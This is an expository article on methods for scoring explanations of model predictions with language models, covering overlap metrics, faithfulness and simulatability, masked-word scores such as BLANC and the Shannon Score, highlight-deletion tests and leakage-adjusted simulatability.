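# Scoring explanations of model predictions with language models

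## What is scored, and what the language model does

Language models that classify texts or answer questions can also explain their answers, often in a sentence or two. Since about 2019, researchers have scored such explanations by giving them to a second language model and measuring how much its predictions improve. The explained model is the one whose prediction is being explained. The scorer is the second model, which papers also call a simulator, an evaluator or a proxy model.

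One question in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, is how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog. Suppose a classifier picks "bark". *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) includes a crowdworker's explanation of this answer, which begins "Bark is the sharp explosive cry of a dog, fox, or seal" and then says that a dog is likely to use a bark to communicate with another dog. The paper also includes a sentence from a database of general statements, "Bark is covering", which contains the answer but is irrelevant to the question. Deleting the crowdworker's first sentence gives a third candidate, which combines the question and the answer into one statement without adding a reason. Chen and colleagues call such texts vacuous. Most people would rank the crowdworker's full explanation highest. It is difficult to get the same ranking from a program, for thousands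 of questions, when there is no correct explanation to compare the candidates with.

### Overlap with human explanations

People have written explanations for the examples in some datasets, and the obvious way to score a model's explanation is to count the words it shares with theirs. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts shared single words and short sequences of words, and gives a score from 0 to 100.

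*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of this method. The researchers collected explanations for SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs in which a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). Each test pair has explanations by three people, so the researchers could also compute a BLEU score for humans by comparing the third explanation with the other two. The human explanations scored 22.51, and those of the researchers' model scored 22.40. But when the researchers read the model's explanations for the first 100 test pairs and graded the 80 for which it had predicted the right label, only 34.68% were correct. The crowdworkers' error rate, in a sample of 1,000, was 9.62%.

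Higher BLEU scores did go with more correct explanations in this experiment. Two other versions of the model had BLEU scores of 24.14 and 27.58, and 49.8% and 64.27% of their explanations were correct. But the better version scored five points above the human figure even though about a third of its explanations were wrong or incomplete, so it is hard to tell from a given BLEU score how good the explanations are.

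One reason is that a prediction can have several good explanations that share almost no words. Kayser and colleagues (2021), who studied questions about images in *e-ViL*, give the example of a picture of a girl and the question of whether she is happy. The answer "yes" could be explained by the big smile on her face or by her team having just scored a goal. They had people rate 3,566 generated explanations and computed the rank correlation between these ratings and ten automatic metrics (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). BLEU with runs of up to four words had a correlation of 0.216. The best of the ten, BERTScore, which compares vector representations of the words instead of the words themselves, had a correlation of 0.293. On the dataset with the most speculative explanations, BLEU had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings.

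*Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) reports that on ECQA, which adds human explanations to CommonsenseQA, BLEU scores matched human ratings well for grammar but poorly for sufficiency and conciseness. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) cites Clinciu and colleagues' finding that BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, follows human judgement clearly better than BLEU, though in the data of Kayser and colleagues BLEURT's correlation with human judgement was only 0.248. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), researchers using e-SNLI compared 50 to 100 randomly chosen explanations with the human ones by hand.

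The objection so far is to poor measures of similarity. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) raises another that applies even to a better measure. Suppose the gold label (the answer that the dataset counts as correct) is A and the explained model predicts B. The human explanation used for comparison supports A. An explanation of the model's prediction should support B, so it will have a lower BLEU score than an explanation that supports A.

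For example, in one e-SNLI pair, the premise is that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that he is touching a truck. The gold label is entailment, and the crowdworker wrote that leaning over the truck implies touching it. If a model answers "neutral", the explanation "a man can lean over a truck without touching it" fits that answer. A copy of the crowdworker's sentence would contradict the model's answer but get the top BLEU score.

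Grading by hand did not close this gap. Camburu and colleagues left explanations of wrong predictions out of their percentages, and Kayser and colleagues counted an explanation as false whenever it justified a wrong answer. But people inspecting a model most need explanations of its wrong predictions, and models sometimes give usable ones. In one example from Camburu and colleagues, the model overlooked the words "facing the camera" in the premise, answered "neutral", and gave an explanation that was sound for that answer.

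### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

The objection rests on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, for which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is a standard reference. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of training a text generator on human-written explanations, which is the usual way to build an explainer. This training makes the output plausible but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. They also consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

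An explanation can also be correct without being faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) cites a definition by Camburu that separates faithfulness from giving a valid argument for the right answer. A model may reach "bark" because the word often occurs near "dog" in its training data. The crowdworker's remark about sharp explosive cries would then be true and helpful but unfaithful.

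Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation, because people cannot see the model's reasoning; if they could, they would not need the explanation. The test should not use gold labels either, because these bring in human ideas of what the model ought to do. Showing that users do better with explanations than without them is also not enough. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words as important when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the model when content words are marked, and their decisions would improve, although the marks have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and will always have some counter-example.

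Free-text explanations are hard to test by these standards. Highlights, the other common kind of explanation, can be tested directly. A highlight marks some words of the input as the important ones, so a researcher can delete them and see whether the explained model loses confidence in its prediction (comprehensiveness), or keep only them and see whether it stays confident (sufficiency). A free-text explanation is not part of the input, so there is nothing to delete, but it can state how the marked words are connected. In e-SNLI, annotators had to highlight words first and then write a sentence that used at least half of them plus some others. For the premise that an adult holds a stick and the hypothesis that an adult walks away empty-handed, a highlight can mark "holds a stick" and "empty-handed", and the sentence adds that holding a stick takes hands.

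Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, judge that free-text explanations by large language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats validating faithfulness tests as still an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Each test therefore relies on a proxy, and the proxies may capture different things.

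Simulatability is one such proxy, and most scores that use a second model build on it. A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. In forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, people receive an input and an explanation and guess the model's output without access to the model. An explanation is good if it helps them guess correctly. A guess is correct if it matches the model's output, whether or not that output matches the gold label.

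Whether this measures faithfulness depends on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg spell out: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under that assumption, an explanation that leads observers to an output other than the model's must be unfaithful. Leading observers to the model's output is much weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful, because they can reach the same answer through different reasoning. The crowdworker's sentence about barking, for example, would lead most people to "bark" whatever happened inside the classifier.

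Human observers are also expensive. Kayser and colleagues employed over 200 annotators for their benchmark, but used automatic metrics to tune their models because human evaluation would have cost too much. This expense is one reason to use a language model as the observer instead.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words, and it outputs a probability for each entry. Two kinds of language model are relevant here, and they differ in which parts of the text they can use.

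A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Most papers report log-probabilities because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle. Hase and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use T5 as the scorer in their experiments. T5 reads its entire input at once and then produces its output from left to right, so the same formula applies to its answers.

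A masked model such as BERT predicts words hidden by a mask symbol, using the text on both sides of each one. In "the dog greeted the other with a ___ and a wagging tail", a masked model can use "wagging tail" to predict the missing word, while a left-to-right model has to predict the word before reaching that phrase. However, a masked model predicts each missing word separately and does not directly give a probability for the whole text.

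To get a label from a left-to-right scorer, researchers usually treat each answer option as a short text, compute its probability after the question, and pick the most likely option. Hase and colleagues do this with T5, using the names of the three relations as the options for SNLI. Dividing each option's probability by the sum over all options makes the probabilities add up to one. Length can distort the comparison because each extra word multiplies the probability by another factor below one, which puts "slip and fall" at a disadvantage against "shampoo". A common remedy is to average the log-probability over the words of an option. Alternatively, researchers can train a small extra layer on top of either kind of model to output one probability per label.

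### With the explanation, minus without it

Chen and colleagues write down the pattern that these scores share. Let x be the input, e the explanation, y the target that the scorer f has to predict, and Perf some measure of how well it does so. Then

score(e) = Perf[f(y | x, e)] − Perf[f(y | x)]

A positive score means that the explanation helped the scorer, and a negative score means that it misled the scorer. The score subtracts the second term because a scorer can often guess the target without the explanation, so a worthless explanation of an easy case would otherwise score highly. Camburu and colleagues cite a result in which a classifier that saw only the hypothesis in SNLI, not the premise, found the gold label 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three labels.

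The template does not yet rank the three explanations of "bark" as a reader would. The vacuous sentence states the answer, so a scorer given it will pick "bark" about as reliably as one given the informative explanation. Even "Bark is covering" contains the right word. How well the scores separate the three explanations depends on four choices that the template leaves open.

The target matters most for faithfulness. LAS, the score of Hase and colleagues, uses the predicted label as the target, so the explanation "a man can lean over a truck without touching it" can score well when the model has answered "neutral". If the target were the gold label, "entailment", the same explanation would score lower because it points away from that label, and the score would depend more on whether the explanation supports the right answer. A scorer can also predict hidden words of the input, as BLANC does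 to measure the quality of summaries. This uses no label, so the score reflects how much of the text's content the explanation carries.

Performance can be measured by accuracy or log-probability, and the two can rank explanations differently. Suppose a question has two options. One explanation raises the scorer's probability for the target from 0.55 to 0.95, and another raises it from 0.45 to 0.55. The first doesn't improve accuracy because the scorer was already right, while the second improves it by a full point because it turns a wrong guess into a right one. However, the first raises log-probability by 0.55 and the second by only 0.20, using natural logarithms. Log-probability captures changes that accuracy misses, but it relies on the scorer's probabilities. Hase and colleagues chose accuracy because T5's probabilities are uncalibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of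 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time.

The simplest text to show the scorer in the "without" condition is the input alone. In REV, Chen and colleagues instead use a vacuous sentence, so that an explanation earns nothing for merely stating the answer. For the question of where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh, with the label "refrigerator", their comparison text is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator".

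Researchers can train the scorer for the task or use a pretrained model as it is. Training teaches the scorer to use explanations, but also teaches it patterns in their wording. Camburu and colleagues found that crowdworkers used different templates for different labels, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs and "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment. They found that 11% of explanations were close to such templates and had those rewritten, but a scorer trained on the rest may still learn to recognise a label from the phrasing. Chen and colleagues paraphrased their own templated comparison sentences to prevent this. A scorer not trained for the task has not learned these quirks of a dataset, but it has prior knowledge. If it already predicts with high confidence that dogs bark, even the best explanation can add very little.

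Either way, the result depends partly on the scorer. Feldhus and Kopf make this criticism of a related practice, in which one language model uses a written description of a neuron in another model to predict when that neuron will be active. A high score there may mean that the description is good or only that the predicting model is good at matching patterns, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

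## Recovering masked words

Researchers first used the prediction of hidden words to judge single sentences, then to judge summaries, and in a reversed form to test highlights.

### Pseudo-log-likelihood

Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, score a whole text with a masked model such as BERT by hiding one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). They hide the first token, record the log-probability that the model gives to the correct one, put it back, hide the second, and so on to the end. The sum is the pseudo-log-likelihood, or PLL:

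PLL(W) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens of W)

Scoring a text of 20 tokens takes 20 runs of the model. The sum is called "pseudo" because it is not the log-probability of the text. The model uses neighbouring tokens to predict each other.

The difference can be large, as with the phrase "San Francisco". GPT-2, reading left to right, gives it a log-probability of −8.693. Most of this (−7.749) comes from "San", which is an unlikely way to begin a text, and "Francisco" adds only −0.944. RoBERTa, a masked model, predicts "San" from "Francisco" almost with certainty (−0.006) and "Francisco" from "San" at −1.000, so the PLL is −1.006. PLL therefore measures how well the words of a text fit together, and a rare but well-formed phrase can score highly.

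PLL works well for judging grammar. BLiMP is a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other is not. The smaller version of BERT gave the acceptable sentence the higher PLL in 84.2% of pairs. A GPT-2 model about three times as large gave it the higher log-probability in 82.6%, and humans chose it in 88.6%.

PLL breaks down on words that the model splits into pieces. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". With only "so" hidden, the other two pieces stand right next to the gap and make it easy to fill. The same goes for each of the other pieces, so the word gets a high score even in a sentence where nobody would expect a souvenir. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, correct this by hiding the target piece together with all later pieces of the same word:

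PLL-word-l2r(W) = Σ over words w, Σ over pieces t of w: log P(piece t | all other words, and the pieces of w before t)

The model now has to predict "so" from the rest of the sentence, then "uven" after "so", then "ir" after both. In a test set where BERT split about a fifth of the words, the original PLL tended to give longer sentences higher scores, although a stand-in for probability should give them lower ones, as the corrected version did. The gain on BLiMP was small, from 85.4% to 86.7% for the smaller RoBERTa. Both versions wrongly give lower scores to words with close synonyms, such as "computer" and "laptop", because the synonyms share the same probability.

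The PLL of an explanation on its own measures only how natural the wording is, so text likelihood is at best a sign of plausibility. To find out what an explanation contains, the scorer has to use it to predict some other text.

### BLANC

*Fill in the BLANC* (Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon, 2020) scores a summary by how many more of the document's masked words BERT recovers when given the summary, because a good summary should make missing words easier to guess. The method uses BERT without further training on summaries.

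Their main version, BLANC-help, goes through the document one sentence at a time. It hides every sixth word, starting with the first, then restores those words and repeats the process starting with the second. After six rounds it has covered the whole sentence. It skips words of fewer than four letters, since BERT can usually guess "the" or "of" without help. The interval of six roughly matches BERT's original training, which hid about 15% of tokens.

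BERT fills each set of gaps twice, once with the summary in front of the sentence and once with a neutral filler in its place. The filler is a row of full stops as long as the summary. Both inputs then have the same length, and a difference in accuracy cannot come from length alone. Each hidden word ends up in one of four counts. Suppose there are 20 hidden words. BERT recovers 7 of them both ways, 4 only with the summary and 1 only with the filler, and it misses the other 8 both times:

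| | Recovered with the summary | Missed with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the filler | S₁₁ = 7 | S₁₀ = 1 |
| Missed with the filler | S₀₁ = 4 | S₀₀ = 8 |

The score is

BLANC-help = (S₀₁ − S₁₀) / (S₀₀ + S₀₁ + S₁₀ + S₁₁) = (4 − 1) / 20 = 0.15

This equals the accuracy with the summary (11/20) minus the accuracy with the filler (8/20), so it follows the "with minus without" template. BERT recovered the single word in S₁₀ with the filler but not with the summary. The score can range from −1 to 1, but real summaries mostly score between 0 and 0.3.

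BLANC-tune briefly trains BERT on many copies of the summary, each with different words hidden, instead of putting text in front of the sentence. It then compares the tuned and original models on the same gaps in the document, using the same four counts. In early experiments, the two versions of BLANC gave similar values.

Vasilyev and colleagues compared BLANC-help with human judgement by having ten annotators rate 555 machine-written summaries of news articles from 0 to 4. The score agreed with the average rating at least as well as about 30% of the annotators agreed with the others. ROUGE, the usual overlap metric for summaries, did about as well, but it requires a human-written summary for comparison. In a larger set of 855 summaries, the correlation between BLANC and the ratings was only 0.22, while a simple comparison of word frequencies in the summary and the document reached 0.28.

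BLANC scores also depend heavily on length. Their correlation with the length of the summary relative to the document was 0.75, compared with 0.31 for the human ratings. This is expected, since a longer summary can include more of the document's words.

A follow-up paper, *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and colleagues, 2020), found that hiding every second word instead of every sixth brought the scores closer to human ratings. It also found that the scores respond only weakly to factual errors. When the researchers introduced errors into 1,500 summaries of Daily Mail articles by swapping names and other entities, the score fell in 56% of cases and rose in 32%. For 1,500 CNN summaries, the figures were 50% and 37%. A swapped name interferes with the recovery of one or two words, and the rest of the summary remains as helpful as before.

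The same researchers tried replacing BLANC's count of correct words with the probability of the correct word. This barely changed the rank correlation with human ratings on one set of 300 summaries (from 0.343 to 0.344) and raised it slightly on another (from 0.174 to 0.199). Log-probabilities did slightly worse than the plain count on both sets.

### The Shannon Score

Log-probabilities did much better in a left-to-right version of the idea. In 1998, Hovy and Lin proposed a game in which three people guess a document letter by letter. The first can see the document, the second can see only a summary, and the third sees neither. The fewer guesses the second person needs, the better the summary. The third person sometimes took over three hours, so the game was never practical. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon, 2022) gave all three roles to GPT-2.

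They start from the information content of a document D, which is its negative log-probability: I(D) = −log P(D). A document that the model finds easy to predict has low information content. I(D | S) is the same quantity when the summary S stands in front as a prompt, and I(D | D) is the value when the document itself does. From these they compute two scores:

Information Difference = I(D) − I(D | S)

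Shannon Score = [I(D) − I(D | S)] / [I(D) − I(D | D)]

The Information Difference is the gain in the document's log-probability. The Shannon Score divides this gain by the gain from having the document itself, which is the largest that could be expected.

In one of their examples, a news story about a gray whale called Varvara has an information content of 580. This drops to 482 given a good one-sentence summary, and to 52 given the story itself. The Information Difference is 98 and the Shannon Score is 98/528, or about 0.19. They also wrote a nonsense summary using the story's own vocabulary, about a humpback that told CNN mammals something about Baja. It lowers the information content to 540, for a Shannon Score of about 0.08. So a meaningless sentence gets two fifths of the good summary's gain just by containing some of the right words.

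SummEval, a public benchmark, has expert ratings for 1,700 summaries by 17 summarisation systems. Egan and colleagues ranked the systems by each metric and by the experts' ratings and computed the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two:

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency with the document | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Difference | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
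| Shannon Score | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| BLANC | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The two new scores look much better than BLANC here, but each number is based on only 17 systems, and the advantage did not carry over to other data. On news summaries from 2002, the correlation with human ratings of how much content the summaries covered was 0.58 for BLANC-help, 0.57 for the Shannon Score and 0.48 for the Information Difference. Larger versions of GPT-2 did not consistently score summaries better than the smallest version.

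Long summaries and summaries with long copied passages also got higher scores. Across the 1,700 summaries, the Information Difference had a correlation of 0.54 with length, compared with 0.21 for the experts' ratings of relevance. If S is a complete copy of the document, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are equal, so the Shannon Score is exactly 1. In a sample of 100 documents, no human-written summary scored above 0.4.

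### What would score well as an explanation

All the experiments so far used summaries. We can infer from the formulas that the scores would also apply to explanations of predictions, with the model's input as the document and the explanation as the summary. Even without an experiment, we can see two problems with this.

An explanation that repeats the input word for word would get a Shannon Score of 1 and a high BLANC score, though it explains nothing. To guard against this in summaries, Vasilyev and colleagues suggest skipping any sentence of the document that the summary copies exactly. That would catch a verbatim copy of the input but not one with a single word changed.

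The more serious problem is that the formulas do not include the predicted label. In the pickup-truck example, "leaning over the truck implies touching it" supports entailment, and "a man can lean over a truck without touching it" supports the neutral label. Both sentences mention leaning, touching and the truck, so a scorer would recover much the same hidden words from either one, and the two explanations would get similar scores whichever label the model had predicted.

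The scores would also put the three explanations of "bark" in the wrong order. "Bark is covering" shares no words with the question about how dogs communicate, so it should rightly score near zero. But the vacuous sentence repeats nearly the whole question and should score very well. The crowdworker's full explanation adds only the definition of a bark, which shares no word with the question except "dog" and so would add almost nothing to the score.

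Short inputs would make the score noisier. A news article has hundreds of words to hide, but a pair of sentences from SNLI has about two dozen tokens, many of them short. With 12 words to hide, one lucky guess changes the BLANC score by 0.08, about half the 0.15 in the worked example.

The scores could plausibly show whether an explanation is about the given input at all. When Egan and colleagues gave their scorer summaries of other articles, these scored below the right summary for all 100 documents. An explanation that fails such a check is probably boilerplate, though passing does not show that it has any connection with the prediction.

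### Hiding the highlighted words

Researchers who evaluate highlights also hide words, but they measure the effect on the explained model's confidence in its own prediction.

Let x be the input, r the highlighted words, x∖r the input without them, and ŷ the predicted label. The two standard measures are comprehensiveness, which deletes the highlighted words, and sufficiency, which keeps only them. In the form that Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, build on, they are

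comprehensiveness = max(0, P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | x∖r))

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | r))

Higher scores are better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) illustrates them with the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model calls positive with a probability of 0.78. The highlight is "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only these two words left, the probability is 0.72, so sufficiency is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. Comprehensiveness could still be only 0.08 if the model called "a witty movie" positive with a probability of 0.70, because "witty" can support the positive prediction without the missing words.

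These measures come closer to measuring faithfulness than BLANC does, because they target the predicted label, use the explained model itself, and don't rely on human opinion or the gold label. But they depend on how the explained model behaves when parts of the text are missing.

A model trained on complete reviews has rarely received a fragment like "gorgeous seductive" as input. If its confidence drops, the cause may be the loss of important information or the strangeness of the input. Replacing words with BERT's mask symbol instead of deleting them does not solve the problem. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that masked models usually train with 12% or 15% of tokens hidden, while these tests hide up to 100%. Further training on a classification task, where no masks occur, probably also makes the model worse at handling them.

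As an early remedy, Hooker and colleagues removed the marked words from the training data as well and retrained the model. If accuracy then falls further than it does after removing random words, the marked words were important. Madsen and colleagues object that this method takes a lot of compute, can leak the gold label, and above all produces a model that is no longer the one whose predictions needed explaining.

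### Refilling the gaps

It seems better to put something natural into the gap, and a masked language model can supply it. In 2020 Kim and colleagues proposed Input Marginalization, which produces highlights this way. To find the importance of a word, it hides the word, lets BERT suggest replacements, and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by BERT's probabilities:

importance(xᵢ) = log-odds[f(x)] − log-odds[Σ_w P_BERT(w | x without xᵢ) · f(x with w in place of xᵢ)]

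Here f is the classifier's probability for the label, and the log-odds of p are log₂(p / (1 − p)). Every text the classifier scores now reads like ordinary English.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) showed that words people marked as important for the label can get an importance near zero when BERT easily recovers them. One film review calls a movie "a good stepping stone" for its director. When "stepping" is masked, BERT gives it a probability of 0.979, so nearly all the refilled texts are identical to the original, and their average prediction barely differs from f(x). The same happens to "stone", and to "hot" and "air" in "hot air balloons", where BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997.

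For predictable words, the importance score reflects how predictable they are, whatever the classifier does with them. Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's final layer with random numbers three times, and the importance of these words stayed near zero each time. A better language model would not help, because it would restore such words even more reliably.

Why had the method looked good in the original tests? Pham and colleagues found that the tests themselves used BERT to replace words. They compared the method with a simple baseline that deletes one word at a time and records the change in the classifier's output. Both produced highlights for the same predictions, and the researchers then removed the top-ranked words, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. A lower area means a better highlight. They ran the test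 once with deletion and once with BERT's top suggestion in place of each removed word:

| Dataset | How the test removes words | Highlights from refilling | Highlights from deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | refilling by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI | deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI | refilling by BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

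Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. Pham and colleagues argue that sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same bias in principle, because they favour highlights produced by deleting words. They then used the retraining test. The simple baseline did better in one setting (74.6% accuracy after removal against 76.2%, where lower is better), and the other differences were not statistically significant.

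Refilling did help in one case. LIME, another method for producing highlights, hides about half of the words at once, which leaves very broken text. When Pham and colleagues had BERT fill those gaps, LIME's highlights improved consistently in the retraining tests but did not match human highlights any better. With so many gaps, BERT has less context and is probably less likely to restore the original words.

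ReAGent, Zhao and Shan's method for models that generate text, also replaces many words at once. It picks 30% of the words in a prompt at random, replaces them with RoBERTa's predictions, and measures how far the probability of the model's original next word falls. If the probability falls a lot, ReAGent raises the importance scores of the replaced words and lowers those of the others. It repeats this with new random choices until it can replace the 70% of words with the lowest scores and still find the original next word among the model's top three predictions. One example prompt mentions arriving in Tennessee and then staying in a favourite city, and the model continues with "Nashville". ReAGent gives the highest scores to "Tennessee" and "city".

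Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, using softened versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. These set random parts of each word's vector to zero instead of removing whole words, and the number of zeros depends on the word's importance. Averaged over tasks or over models, ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 comparisons. The test does not refill words, so this result does not have the bias that Pham and colleagues found. However, vectors with random zeros are unlike the usual input to a language model.

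The natural replacements were also probably not what made the highlights good. In an appendix, Zhao and Shan used random words from the vocabulary instead. Soft comprehensiveness was then higher on all six models (5.6 compared with 2.3 on the smallest GPT-2, for example), and soft sufficiency was higher on four, mostly by very little. RoBERTa's suggestions did clearly make the search faster. It took between about 100 and 370 steps on average, compared with more than 3,000 with random words.

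### Training the model to accept masks

Madsen and colleagues change the explained model instead of the replacement words. While training it for its task, they leave half of the examples in each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. Inputs with masks in any number and position therefore resemble the model's training data.

They check whether masked text is familiar to the model with a statistical test that compares the model's internal activations on that text with those on masked validation data. The test can show that an input is unfamiliar, but passing it doesn't prove that the input is familiar. They then hide the tokens a highlight ranks as most important, recompute the importance of the remaining tokens, and repeat until none are left. The highlight counts as faithful if the model performs worse during this process than when random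 tokens are hidden.

The method was applied to 16 datasets and nine ways of computing importance. Those that work by hiding words became consistently more faithful, which makes sense because the model can now handle the inputs they produce. The method avoids the main objection to retraining, since the model being tested is the one people would use. However, the model has to be trained this way from the start, so the method doesn't help someone who wants to check an existing model.

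### Comparing with random words

For existing models, Basu and Chakraborty accept that every way of removing words distorts the input. Their framework, ICE, compares a highlight with random highlights of the same size. A random selection leaves a text that is about as broken, so a highlight that beats it must owe its advantage to the choice of words. They first compute how much of the prediction survives when only the highlighted words stay intact:

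NSR(r) = (s(x with only r intact) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

NSR stands for normalised score retention, s is the model's score for its prediction, and s(∅) is the score for an empty input. NSR is also computed for 50 random sets of words, and a highlight's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats. A useless highlight would have a win rate of about 50%. A highlight is called faithful if its win rate is above 60% and "anti-faithful" if it is below 50%.

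They remove words either by deletion or by retrieval infill, which replaces the unmarked words with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that would give away a label. These replacements keep the length of the text and will rarely restore the original words, so they avoid the problem with BERT's suggestions, but they don't produce good English. The film review, for example, becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". In the illustration, the score is 0.72 after deletion, 0.61 after infill, and 0.50 for an empty input. NSR is therefore 0.79 with deletion and 0.39 with infill, and the win rate drops from 92% to 68%.

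Basu and Chakraborty ran this on seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, with highlights that marked the top 20% of tokens. The largest gap between deletion and infill was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, with highlights based on the model's attention weights. These highlights beat random words 86.4% of the time under deletion but only 42.6% under infill, so they would count as clearly faithful by the first test and worse than random by the second. On long film reviews, the gap went the other way for most models. The rates for Llama 3.2 were 71.3% under deletion and 91.8% under infill.

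Gaps this large were not typical. On the short texts, the median difference between the two ways of removing words was 1.7 points in favour of deletion, and for Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI the two win rates were almost identical (77.3% and 77.5%). In 5 of 28 comparisons, the choice of method moved the result across 55%, the threshold above which the researchers see at least weak evidence of faithfulness. They recommend reporting both figures and treating a gap between them as a measure of uncertainty, which seems right, since there is no strong reason to consider either method the correct one.

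The comparison with random words may matter more than the choice between deletion and infill. In 18 of 56 English results under deletion, the highlights did worse than random ones, mostly when they came from gradients (how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each word's vector). Gradient highlights often marked function words at the start of a sentence. A raw comprehensiveness score can fail to show this. In a separate experiment, Basu and Chakraborty scored whole steps in the written reasoning of ten larger models and compared raw scores with win rates in 120 cases. The two disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, raw comprehensiveness was 0.86, which looks excellent, but the win rate was 20% because removing almost anything would have damaged the output about as much.

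Basu and Chakraborty also used their win rates to test whether people find faithful highlights more plausible. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on e-SNLI, they measured the overlap between each highlight and the words that human annotators had marked. The correlation between overlap and win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models. With about 400 examples per model, they could expect to detect a correlation of 0.14, so the results rule out a strong correlation for these highlights but not a weak one.

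The result for GPT-2 is less informative than the other two. With three different prompts, it got only 31% to 34% of e-SNLI labels right, about the same as random guessing. Human annotators mark the words that make the gold label correct, and there is no reason to expect a model that cannot find that label to depend on the same words. The figures for Mistral and DeepSeek are better evidence that agreement with people is a poor guide to faithfulness, if these larger models can do the task.

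## Predicting the model's answer from its explanation

Simulatability measures how well an observer can predict the model's label using its explanation, whereas masked-word recovery ignores that label. For Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability (LAS), Hase and colleagues used a language model as the observer.

LAS starts with the usual measure, which is the scorer's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. The subtraction accounts for inputs that the scorer can predict without the explanation, but an explanation can still score well by giving the answer away, which is known as label leakage. To control for leakage, LAS also separates explanations that give away the answer from those that don't.

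### Computing LAS

The scorer is T5-Base, a model with 220 million parameters. Hase and colleagues train it on inputs and explanations, with the explained model's predictions as the labels. They remove the whole input or the whole explanation from some randomly chosen training examples, so that one scorer learns to predict the answer from both texts and from either one alone. Without this step, the scorer relied too heavily on explanations, and when it had only the input it did worse than a model trained on inputs alone. This would have set the baseline too low and made every explanation look more helpful than it was.

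For each test case, the scorer makes three predictions. Let c be 1 if a prediction matches the explained model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. With x for the input and e for the explanation, each case has a gain and a leakage indicator:

gain = c(x, e) − c(x)

k = c(e)

The gain is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it did the opposite, and 0 otherwise. An explanation counts as leaking (k = 1) if the scorer can predict the answer from it without the input. The score is then

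LAS₁ = mean gain over the leaking cases

LAS₀ = mean gain over the non-leaking cases

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

One question in CoS-E, a set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA, is where John found his old water hose, given that it was near his car. The options are a garden shed, a hardware store and a garage. A model picked the garage and explained that "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". The scorer predicted the model's answer incorrectly from the question alone and correctly with the explanation, so the gain is 1, the highest possible. The explanation is false and leaks the answer, but LAS only puts it in the leaking group, without reducing the gain.

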